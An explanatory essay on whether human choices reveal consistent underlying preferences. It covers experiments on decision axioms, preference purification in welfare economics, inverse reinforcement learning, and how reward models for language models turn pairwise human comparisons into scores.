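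The most influential experiment of this kind, reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. Its 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, were asked whether they wanted certain axioms applied as rules to make choices for them. The experimenters explained each rule with coloured circles that stood for unspecified gambles with prizes of up to 30 dollars. To check whether people would accept any rule they were shown, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each one, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". About 85 per cent of participants accepted a typical axiom and about 10 per cent its opposite. Everyone then chose between actual gambles, and those who had accepted an axiom broke it just as often as those who had not.

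Finally, participants saw each rule they had broken beside the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. They resolved 47 per cent of the 468 conflicts with the axioms by changing their choices and 13 per cent by dropping the axiom, and left 37 per cent unresolved. Results varied widely between rules. The last two rows of the table below come from an online follow-up with 500 people.

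| Rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer when the same question comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Same choice after an unchosen option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence (a weaker form of independence) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
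| Dominance (take the gamble with better chances at every prize level) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| The opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

To limit pressure to agree, Nielsen and Rehbeck used neutral wording, made revision voluntary and treated the absurd rules in the same way as the sensible ones. The last precaution counts against their result for independence, because online participants who had accepted independence adjusted their choices to fit it no more often than those who had accepted its opposite adjusted theirs. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were also more likely to revise their choices to fit independence. They did so in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent, while high scorers did the two about equally often. This looks at least as much like deference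 as insight. Participants also left more conflicts unresolved towards the end, which may be a sign of fatigue.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. People corrected themselves more often for an axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule about disappearing options. A retest of the rule about disappearing options with 451 new participants confirmed the result, though the effect was smaller. In other cases there were too few data to show much. For example, there were only seven conflicts with the opposite of the rule about repeated questions. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people often fail to see how they have broken the more complicated axioms, even after an explanation. If so, a person who does not correct a conflict with independence has not necessarily endorsed that conflict.

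In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried to solve this problem by making the axioms easier to understand. They broke independence into six simple parts and used only probabilities of 25 and 50 per cent. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them repeated the task a few weeks later. One part of independence, for instance, requires people to choose the same way whether a gamble is described in two stages or in one. At first, 26 per cent of the returning students chose differently when only the description had changed. The researchers put such pairs of choices side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both or differently.

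Students revised inconsistent pairs of choices 46 per cent of the time. They revised consistent pairs, which were about half of those they reviewed, only 2 per cent of the time. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent of those possible, and preference cycles from 38 to 5 per cent. However, students did not become any more willing to ignore how things might otherwise have gone, which Machina thought might reasonably matter. The students never adopted a general axiom that they could later drop.

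Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that any procedure like theirs puts some pressure on participants, because the question hints that something is wrong. The consistent pairs show that students did not change their answers just because they were asked to look again. These pairs cannot rule out embarrassment, since students with consistent answers had nothing to be embarrassed about. But embarrassment should also have affected answers on the exceptional axiom, and it did not.

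*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports a German experiment that found more deliberate violations than mistakes, reversing the earlier balance. The experiment left out the absurd rules, whose presence may have made the real axioms look better by comparison. The researchers showed 237 students all their choices, including the consistent ones, and let them revise everything related to an axiom at once. They also counted people who had never accepted the axiom, whom Nielsen and Rehbeck had left out of the revision stage. About a quarter of the patterns of behaviour were violations that the researchers could clearly classify, and 70 per cent of these were intentional. The intentional share was 45 per cent for dominance, 73 per cent for transitivity and 91 per cent for branch independence.

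Much of this reversal comes from whom the researchers counted. Among people who had accepted the axiom at the start, only 13 per cent of clear dominance violations were intentional, as were 43 per cent of clear transitivity violations. The definition also counts a student who declined an axiom, broke it and then changed nothing as having broken it on purpose, even if she was merely tired. Herweg and colleagues considered fatigue, and found that 29 per cent of people classed as intentional had changed their minds about the axiom, against 3 per cent of those classed as mistaken. But about 70 per cent of the intentional group had not changed their minds. Together, the two experiments suggest that people who accept an axiom in the abstract often want to follow it, and that many people do not accept it.

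### Reasons for keeping the pattern

Someone who stands by an inconsistent choice may simply be stubborn, so it matters whether she could give a good reason. For Allais's pattern, the philosopher Lara Buchak offers one in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Expected utility fixes how much each possible outcome counts by its probability alone. Buchak thinks people may also decide how much weight to give to the worse and better possibilities within a gamble. For a gamble that pays y with probability p and something worse, x, otherwise, she proposes the value

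u(x) + r(p)[u(y) − u(x)].

The function r(p) is the weight this person gives to a probability p of doing better. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's value.

Suppose such a person assigns utilities of 0, 100 and 110 to winning nothing, £2,400 and £2,500. In Allais's first question, the certain £2,400 is worth 100 to her. The gamble gives her a 99 per cent chance of at least £2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of the extra 10 units of utility, so it is worth 0.99² × 100 + 0.33² × 10, or about 99.1, and she takes the certain money. In the second question, the 34 per cent chance of £2,400 is worth 0.34² × 100, or about 11.6, and the 33 per cent chance of £2,500 is worth 0.33² × 110, or about 12.0, so she takes the gamble on £2,500. She knows the odds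 and has applied the same rule to both questions.

Buchak argues that people may decide for themselves how to trade security against opportunity, much as they decide how to trade money against leisure. People live only once, so a high average payoff need not persuade them to take a gamble. Critics reply that people who reason this way will sometimes turn down free information, because learning more can lead them to a later choice that they now want to avoid. Buchak accepts this consequence. Her defence covers only people who follow a stable rule, not those who change their minds when the experimenter rewords the question. A cautious rule of this kind also cannot produce the reverse of Allais's pattern, which many participants show in some experiments.

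John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), defends some apparent cycles in preference by describing the outcomes more fully. Three gambles from the materials Herweg and colleagues used, with prizes in euros, illustrate this. A single draw decides which column applies to all three.

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 |

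A person who hates regret may choose option C over B to avoid getting 3 euros when she could have had 9, and B over A to avoid getting 5 when she could have had 14. But she may choose A over C, because she would regret getting 9 when she could have had 24 even more. These choices form a cycle, and 21 of 100 people made them in a 1991 experiment with smaller prizes. However, if "9 euros" and "9 euros after turning down 24" are different outcomes, her preferences contain no cycle, because she never ranked the same thing both above and below another.

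This move can excuse too much. If any difference between two situations may count as a difference in outcome, nobody ever breaks transitivity, and Mr S. could say that being an assistant after refusing a professorship is a special kind of job. Broome therefore allows people to distinguish outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Regret might be such a difference, but the colour of the experimenter's tie would not. Drawing that line requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, and an AI would have to make that judgement before it could apply transitivity to a person's choices.

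Ruth Chang and Joseph Raz argue that gaps in people's preferences need not be mistakes. If careers in law and music were exactly equally good for the woman choosing between them, an extra 500 pounds a year as a clarinettist should make her choose music. Often such a small improvement doesn't settle the choice, so the two careers can't be equally good. Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), concludes that such options are incommensurable, and that reason leaves her free to choose either. Chang thinks they can still be compared, but that neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Broome suspects that the comparison is merely vague, as it may be vague whether a man is bald. Another view is that a ranking exists but the woman doesn't know it, so more information might help her.

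Raz also argues that some refusals to compare are part of what people value. Many people think that someone who would name a price for giving up a friend's company does not understand friendship. Raz can accept that people often move away from friends for better-paid jobs, because someone who takes the job need not think the salary is worth more than the friends. If he is right, an AI that puts a price on a friendship to complete its user's preferences misrepresents the friendship, and the user would have good reason to object.

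### Which inconsistencies are errors?

The clearest errors are those for which nobody has offered a reason. When people change their choice because an option they did not want has disappeared, they usually correct themselves once they notice, and this result has been replicated. They also mostly correct themselves when they have given two different answers to the same question. The reverse of Allais's pattern, which has no well-known defence, is probably also an error. In Osnabrück, the people who broke independence were at first split fairly evenly between the two patterns, but after everyone had read an argument, 50 people gave Allais's pattern and only 11 gave the reverse.

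Choices that change with the description of a gamble are usually errors too, but choices of dominated gambles show why some care is needed. About half of the German students chose a dominated gamble at least once when they could see what each gamble would pay on the same draw. When the experimenters instead listed each gamble's prizes in order, none of another 112 students did so. An ordered list makes the better gamble easier to see, which suggests that the earlier choices were mistakes, but it also hides what the chooser might miss on a particular draw, which suggests that they came from a wish to avoid regret.

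A student whose preferences form a cycle because she lost track over a long series of retirement choices, and who corrects them when she sees the choices together, has made a mistake, but a student whose preferences form a cycle because she wants to avoid regret may not have. It is still unclear whether violating the independence axiom is an error, because the experimental results conflict and there are serious arguments on both sides. The experiments also used small or hypothetical sums, whereas Allais was concerned with very large ones.

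These experiments provide very little evidence about incomplete preferences. Nielsen and Rehbeck made participants pick one gamble from every set, so nobody could report being unable to compare them. The best-known money pump against incomplete preferences fails against anyone who remembers what she has turned down. An AI that finds its user cannot compare some options therefore has no good evidence that she has made a mistake, and it would have to use its own judgement to rank them for her.

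## Is there a rational agent inside a person for an AI to find?

If some of a person's inconsistent choices are mistakes, an AI might be able to discount them and identify consistent underlying preferences. Economists tried this before AI researchers did. Behavioural welfare economics, the study of what is good for people who don't behave like Homo economicus, usually treats an observed choice as a true preference plus an error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls removing these errors "preference purification".

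Critics of purification argue that nothing in psychology points to a rational agent beneath people's errors. A related problem arises in designing machines that infer what people want from their behaviour. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone, however much of it a machine observes, does not show which part comes from preference and which from error. Somebody has to add assumptions, and some of those are judgements about what matters in a person's life.

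### True preference plus error

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made purification popular with the example of a cafeteria. Customers tend to take the food at the front of the counter, so any arrangement the manager chooses influences what they eat. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to pick the one that makes customers better off, as judged by the customers themselves. By this they mean what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control.

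The advice works only if these improved customers would rank cake and fruit the same way wherever the food stood. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, see no reason to expect this. They imagine an ordinary customer, Joe, who takes whichever of the two is more prominent, and a SuperReasoner who shares Joe's feelings but has perfect information, memory, logic and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much pleasure he would get from the cake, but he can't work out from these facts how much pleasure his health is worth. If reasoning doesn't settle that, he can follow the same inclination as Joe and take whatever is at the front without breaking any rule of logic.

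Infante and colleagues conclude that purification relies on an imaginary inner rational agent, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Few economists would describe people this way, but many calculate as if the description were true. Psychologists can explain why Joe's choice varies by showing how the display directs his attention, and calling one pattern of attention correct and the others mistaken adds nothing to that explanation.

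The slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1, and it seems to help with problems that System 1 cannot handle. One could identify System 2 with the inner agent and System 1 with the shell, but there is no obvious reason why such a late addition should be able to run a person's life alone, let alone rank everything completely and consistently.

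Even a plain inconsistency may not show which of the conflicting choices was wrong. In another version of the coffee-mug experiment, students who already had a mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, so the difference in wording looks like a poor reason for the difference in price, but this doesn't show that $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low. In a 1998 study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if asked in the late afternoon, when they were hungry. The time of day when they were asked is no reason to want a different snack a week later, but it doesn't follow that the healthy snack was the right choice.

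Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a way to settle such conflicts by calculation. They consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to questions about risky treatments break the axioms of expected utility. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers to estimate how heavily the patient weights each probability and each loss. She then replaces his probability weights with the plain probabilities, removes the extra weight on losses, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

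This procedure treats the patient's weights as errors of reasoning. People who give Allais's answers do weight a fall from 100 to 99 per cent more heavily than a fall from 11 to 10, as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities. But the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and they could repeat them correctly. On Buchak's account of risk, the doctor would be removing part of what the patient cares about.

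Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, defends purification, though with reservations about its use in policy, and denies that it needs an inner agent. Suppose Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. In Hausman's view, an observer can tell from these ordinary facts, without believing in a second, more rational Joe, that health matters more to Joe than sweets and that he would prefer the fruit if he were free of error.

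The same three critics, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, answered him in *'On the Econ within'* (2016), which fills in more of Joe's life. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict about their resolutions. In the cafeteria, hungry and facing the cake, he weighs all this and takes the cake. That evening, no longer hungry and looking at his waistline in the mirror, he weighs it again and wishes he had taken the fruit. But if he had been short of money and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that instead. Asking Joe which moment is most typical of his true self does not help, because his answer may also depend on when he gives it.

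Hausman also suggests running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues object, pointing to preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method, so an experimenter looking for the true preference would not know which answer to keep.

The dispute is partly about how many cases resemble Hausman's original one. His critics accept that some do. For example, energy companies sometimes sell exactly the same electricity under different tariffs, and customers who find the tariffs confusing often fail to choose the cheapest. We can call that a mistake without assuming an inner agent, because the options can be ranked by the size of the bill, whatever the customer thinks. There is no such independent ranking of cake and fruit. Hausman doesn't claim that sound reasoning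 must always produce a ranking, and without one, a choice that varies with the display is not necessarily an error.

A person's purified preferences can also be defined without any hidden agent, as the preferences she would have if she were consistent but otherwise changed as little as possible. This avoids the psychological objection. But circular preferences can be made consistent in several ways, and none is obviously the smallest change.

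For practical purposes, Infante and colleagues recommend describing the doctor's procedure more modestly, as regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment must assign each job-seeker one home, even though some have two and others have none. She chooses more or less arbitrarily so that her data fit her model, and does not claim to have discovered where people really live. The doctor could regularise the patient's answers in the same way because she has to choose a treatment. An AI could also build a utility function for its user this way, but it could not then justify overriding the user by claiming that the function was what she really wanted.

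### Rankings that no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, stop looking for hidden preferences and use only choices. They rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If Joe sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, they do not rank the two. If he never chooses the stale sandwich when cake or fruit is available, they rank both above the sandwich.

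This ranking cannot be circular, even if the person's choices between pairs are. Suppose a woman who is offered two drinks at a time picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. For all three rankings to hold, she must also refuse each drink on any longer menu that includes the one she picked over it. Offered all three, she would have to refuse every one, but the proof assumes that she chooses something from every finite menu. If she takes tea, cocoa no longer ranks above tea, because she has chosen tea when cocoa was available. Tea still ranks above coffee and coffee above cocoa, but tea and cocoa are unranked.

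The rule often narrows the options without picking one. Suppose a shopper has £100 to divide between wine and everything else, and an irrelevant number she has just seen affects how much she spends on wine. She spends £20 after seeing a low number, £50 after a high one, and something in between after numbers in between. If her choices are otherwise orderly, any amount from £20 to £50 is as good as another under the rule. Spending £10 or £60 is worse, because she prefers some amount within the range whichever number she has seen. The range shrinks as the number's influence shrinks, until the rule gives the same answer as ordinary economics.

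An AI that followed this rule would have little licence to correct anyone. Whatever a person chooses from a menu counts as a best option on that menu, so the rule on its own would endorse the customer's expensive electricity tariff. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those people make when something has impaired their attention or their ability to carry out a decision. But excluding a choice means judging it a bad guide, and the rule was supposed to avoid that judgement. If somebody plans on Monday to have fruit on Tuesday and then takes cake, one analyst may discard Tuesday's choice as a lapse, while another may discard Monday's because the planner could not yet smell the cake. Bernheim and Rangel say that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

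The analyst must also decide which features of a situation count as part of the options. If "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" are different foods, Joe never contradicts himself, but the analyst can learn almost nothing from his choices about what to give him in a new cafeteria. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would remain if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if a friend picks it, but if the friend decides for Joe, there is no longer a moment at which Joe decides. They accept that other analysts may classify features differently.

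Bernheim and Rangel respect people's choices as such, rather than as evidence of underlying preferences. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that a framework like theirs can therefore avoid Sugden's objection to hidden preferences. It does so by leaving some options unranked, so a machine that needs a complete utility function would have to get the missing rankings from another source.

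### Inferring wants from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the nearest equivalent to purification in machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a machine learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, so it needs a model of how her wants lead to her actions. Ng and Russell's early version assumed that she acts optimally given what she wants.

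Most later researchers assume that people are roughly rational, and many use the Boltzmann model, named after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles it resembles:

P(c) ∝ exp(βE[U(c)]).

P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and E[U(c)] is that option's expected utility to her. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the values for all the options must be scaled to add up to one. The number β measures how reliably she chooses what she likes. If cake has a utility of 1 and fruit 0, she takes the cake half the time when β is 0, 73 per cent of the time when it is 1 and more than 99 per cent when it is 5.

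The Boltzmann model lets a machine learn from people who sometimes make mistakes, and engineers use a version of its formula to fit reward models for training language models. But the model treats mistakes as random noise and assumes that people make serious ones less often than minor ones. If someone resolves every morning to eat fruit and takes cake every lunchtime, her behaviour is consistent rather than random, and a machine that observes her lunches will conclude that she likes cake. The model also handles duplicate options badly. Putting a second, identical slice of cake on the counter raises the predicted chance that she eats cake from 73 to 84 per cent, although she has no new reason to want it.

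A deeper difficulty is that the formula contains only the product of β and the utility, so different combinations of the two can predict exactly the same choices. Suppose a woman takes cake over fruit at 73 lunches out of 100. If β is 1, the cake must be worth 1 unit more to her than the fruit. If β is 2, it must be worth half a unit more. If β is −1, it must be worth 1 unit less, and she tends to choose what she likes less.

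### Three explanations for eating cake

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed that this problem does not depend on the Boltzmann formula. They divided an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. A planner may be rational, biased or bizarre. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner.

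Take a woman who eats a slice of cake. At least three explanations fit.

- She likes cake and is rational, so she takes what she likes.
- She dislikes cake and is anti-rational, so she reliably takes whatever she likes least.
- She has no preference about cake, and eats it by reflex when she sees it.

An AI acting on the first explanation would bring her more cake, and one acting on the second would take the cake away. Under the third, she has no preference for it to satisfy. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right. If she refuses cake after a large lunch, she may dislike cake when she is full, or be anti-rational and long for it when she is full, or have a reflex that stops when her stomach is full. Ng and Russell's problem is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. That problem is milder, because if the person is known to be rational, a machine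 can rule out many of those functions by watching her in new situations.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether it would help here, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express it. Any adequate explanation must contain enough information to generate the woman's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The crude explanations are only a few lines longer than that program. The reflex version consists of the program plus a statement that she wants nothing. The rational version uses the same program and gives her a point for each thing she does. The anti-rational version reverses the sign of the reward and makes her seek the lowest score.

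A sensible explanation might be that she likes cake, cares about her health, and underestimates how tired she will feel in the afternoon. It has to generate the same behaviour and also distinguish her preferences from her mistakes. That probably makes it longer than the crude explanations, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only informally. They did prove that reversing the signs in any explanation barely changes its length, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish the right account of a person from its sign-reversed version.

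Hardly anyone would take the anti-rational explanation seriously, because people assume that others are mostly trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, one that comes from outside the observations. A designer can rule out the anti-rational explanation by building this assumption into a machine, but more plausible explanations remain. If the woman eats cake at lunch and regrets it at night, she may prefer fruit and be prone to lapses, or she may prefer cake and be prone to pointless guilt. She is fairly rational in both accounts, but they call for opposite kinds of help. An engineer who tries to choose between them faces the same problem as Joe in front of the mirror.

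Brain scans would provide more evidence and might rule out a simple reflex. But a scan that found one circuit responding to sweetness and another to the thought of illness would not show which one an AI should assist. The theorem applies only to behaviour, but anyone using more detailed data must still decide which parts count as wants and which as interference.

Armstrong took up that step in a 2019 research agenda on synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function. He starts from small comparisons that people make in their heads. For example, a man at the kerb imagines a car hitting him and judges that this would be worse than waiting. Armstrong treats this judgement as a fragment of what the man wants, because the man made it himself using his own picture of the situation. A machine would collect many such fragments, weight them, and combine them into one utility function,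 settling conflicts partly by the man's preferences about his own preferences, such as a wish to be less jealous. Armstrong does not claim that this function was in the man's head all along. Other reasonable ways of combining the fragments would produce other functions, and he hopes for an adequate one that avoids disasters. His agenda is therefore closer to regularisation than to purification, and the choice of weights would need its own defence.

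### Learning the biases together with the preferences

A machine can recover preferences from flawed behaviour if somebody tells it which flaws to look for. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman gave a program models of people who have false beliefs or overvalue immediate rewards. In one scenario, a man walking to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If he had wanted a doughnut from the start, he would have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. The program can infer that he preferred the café but gave in to temptation at close range. Many people shown similar journeys also explained the choices by weaknesses of this kind.

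The program could reach this conclusion because its authors had already classed the pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan tried to learn the biases from behaviour instead. They trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated agents, some short-sighted and others over- or underconfident, while also inferring the agents' goals. Because of results like Armstrong and Mindermann's, they had to give the network further help. In one version they gave it the agents' goals for some of the tasks, and in another they started it off with the assumption that the agents were close to rational. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network imitated planning inexactly, which reduced the gain.

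Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas (2024) obtained useful results by allowing for only one kind of error. Their model assumes that people reason correctly but stop early, and it infers both a person's goal and how long she thinks. It did as well as Boltzmann models or better in tests on navigating mazes, interpreting what speakers meant and human chess games. The assumption suits chess because both players want to win, so a losing move is a failure to think far enough. If the model inferred that someone had stopped thinking early about whether to have children, it would be harder to say what it had measured.

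In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with systematic biases and had a machine interpret their behaviour as if their mistakes were random. The machine's estimates of what they wanted were sometimes worse than its initial guess. With the right model of the bias, however, it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. The Boltzmann model shows how this is possible. A perfectly rational person who prefers cake chooses it every time, whether she likes it slightly or enormously. An unreliable chooser takes it more often the more she likes it, so a machine that knows how unreliable she is can infer the strength of her preference from her choices.

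Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2022) found that a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. This second result is somewhat reassuring, provided that people have a true reward function to infer. A simulated agent always has one, because the experimenter wrote it. Such an agent is a Homo economicus with a known defect, and success with it cannot show that real people have a reward function behind their defects.

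Predicting what people will do is different from knowing what they want. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models did in nearly all the experiments. Such a system might predict that Joe will take whatever is at the front and complain about it later. But even a perfect predictor couldn't show which of Armstrong and Mindermann's three explanations is correct, since all three make the same predictions.

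In the same year, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the computer game Minecraft. The assistant had to infer from its partner's actions which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses she was building. It significantly reduced the number of actions that human participants needed. This is a real success for inferring goals from imperfect behaviour, but each participant had a definite house to build. The experiment did not include people who were unsure what they wanted, or whose wants changed with the situation.

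### Minds with several parts

Perhaps people do not have goals in the way that a Minecraft builder does. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, describes an alternative in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). He draws on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and reduces its errors by either changing the prediction or acting to make it true. In Kulveit's version, many parts of the mind each track something, such as hunger or social status, and prompt action when it departs from the level they predict. The person's behaviour results from the interaction between these parts.

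If he is right, wants and beliefs are hard to separate even in principle. Someone who firmly expects to fail may act in ways that bring failure about, because doing so makes her prediction come true. A machine that inferred her goals from her behaviour would conclude that she wanted to fail, and might help her do so. A version of this problem also arises without predictive processing, because in one standard form of decision theory a single set of preferences can fit more than one combination of beliefs and utilities.

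A person's parts might each have something like a utility function although the person has none. Kulveit compares the mind to two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they keep betraying each other, they get a result neither wants. Someone who lies awake, too tired to work and too anxious to rest, may be in a similar deadlock, in which case the sleeplessness serves no goal.

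Kulveit expects people to look most like Homo economicus when one part is in charge, or when the parts have struck a bargain. People should be fairly consistent when they exchange shares for money, and much less so when they trade money against free time or friendship. This fits the budget experiments, in which people divided sums of money in a fairly orderly way, but those experiments did not test trading money against friendship. He presents the theory as his best guess and says he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience. He is more confident of the broad claim that utility functions are not a natural description of human motivation.

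An AI that questions its user may not avoid the problem, because the wording of a question can determine which part of the person answers. Joe's concern with how he looks shapes his answer to a question about cholesterol, while his hunger shapes his answer to one about lunch. An AI with some freedom over what to ask could get almost any answer without lying. Kulveit suspects that the conscious part of a person, which does the explaining, is largely occupied with keeping up appearances, so an AI that listened only to that part might learn the rules of polite society and mistake them for what the person wants.

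A commenter on the post was more hopeful, arguing that if a mind consists of many agents, each with its own utility function, an AI could serve them all, given a fair way to divide benefits among them. The search for one hidden agent would then become a bargaining problem, which economists have studied for decades. But someone would also have to count the agents and decide how much each one matters. A ten-minute craving may not deserve the same weight as a ten-year career plan, and neither behaviour nor bargaining theory determines how much weight each should get.

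Kulveit and Rose Hadshar developed the idea in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023). They point out that most definitions of alignment between an AI and a person assume that the person already agrees with herself. If she doesn't, an AI that does "what she wants" may amplify one side of an inner conflict. Consulting her preferences about her preferences may just move the conflict up a level. For example, a man may wish that he did not want to smoke, and also wish that he were less severe with himself about smoking. Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that such a person could settle into many stable sets of preferences. Which one he reached would then depend on where the AI started and what it encouraged.

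Charlie Steiner questions whether the parts are agents either. He argues that humans aren't agents by comparing them to a thermostat that turns on a furnace whenever a sensor downstairs is too cold. An observer might say that the thermostat wants the whole house warm. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them, and it behaves as if it wanted only the ground floor warm. Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these it really wanted, because each is a convenient description within a certain range of circumstances. As the observer considers a wider range, the description gets closer to an account of the wiring, until mentioning what the thermostat wants adds nothing.

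Steiner thinks that no single description of a person's behaviour is the privileged one that contains their true values. He uses himself as an example. Among wild plants, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. Near a bag of Doritos, he would seem to want tasty food, and if somebody gave him heroin, he would seem to want more heroin. A more mechanical description covers more of these cases, but it has no better claim to contain his true values. Steiner accepts that people want things in the everyday sense, but he denies that a machine could find out what they want by assuming that they are agents and fitting the best model.

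Commenters on his argument noticed an important difference between people and thermostats, which is that people have opinions about what they want. A person can object to being described as someone who wants heroin, and can act on the objection. That gives an AI more to go on than a thermostat's behaviour does. But these opinions come from a mind that changes with its circumstances, and treating them as authoritative is another normative assumption.

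### Assumptions that would make the search succeed

The search is easiest when there is a standard outside the person. If two tariffs supply the same electricity, an AI can assume that a customer would rather pay less, and it will rarely be wrong. The Minecraft assistant had a similar advantage, because its partner's goal was fixed before she started. Many everyday tasks, such as finding a file or correcting a sum, also have an outside standard, and an AI can help with them without a theory of the person's deepest preferences.

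A designer could also assume that a particular pattern is always a bias. The present-biased saver, for example, accepts 100 today over 110 in a month. If the designer treats her extra preference for immediate rewards as an error, the AI can remove it from the calculation and conclude that she prefers the 110, but if he treats it as part of her taste, the AI should let her have the 100. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) showed that when people discount the future at a changing rate, their behaviour generally does not reveal enough about their reward function to work out which plan would serve it best.

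An AI could also find a rational agent inside a person by assuming that every broken axiom is an error, but if it acted on that assumption, it would overrule the people in Herweg and colleagues' experiment who broke axioms on purpose. The assumption looks much safer for choices that change when an unwanted option disappears, because people usually correct those themselves.

A designer might instead show the person her conflicting choices side by side and treat her verdict as authoritative. This would settle many small conflicts, but the designer would have to decide when to ask her and how to word the question. He would also have to show that her verdict stayed roughly the same when those details changed. If it did not, he could add a rule for weighing one occasion, or one part of the mind, against another, or he could have the AI leave those options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do with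 Joe's cake and fruit.

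## What do today's AI systems take people to be?

Developers who train chatbots on people's judgements have to make assumptions about what people are like, whether or not they state them. The most common method gives every answer a single score, which cannot represent a person's mixed feelings about it. When researchers asked several language models to predict how people would gamble, the models predicted more rational choices than people actually make. In their published documents on how their models should behave, Anthropic and OpenAI describe a less consistent user, who may want something now and later regret getting it.

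### How comparisons become scores

To build a reward model, engineers show raters a question with two answers that a language model has written, and ask which is better. They then train a second model to give each answer a score, r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

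P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A. This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β included in the scores. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the formula predicts that 88 per cent of raters will pick A. Training finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B, and there are no other comparisons, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85.

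Engineers then train the language model to give answers that earn high scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but its standard version uses the same formula.
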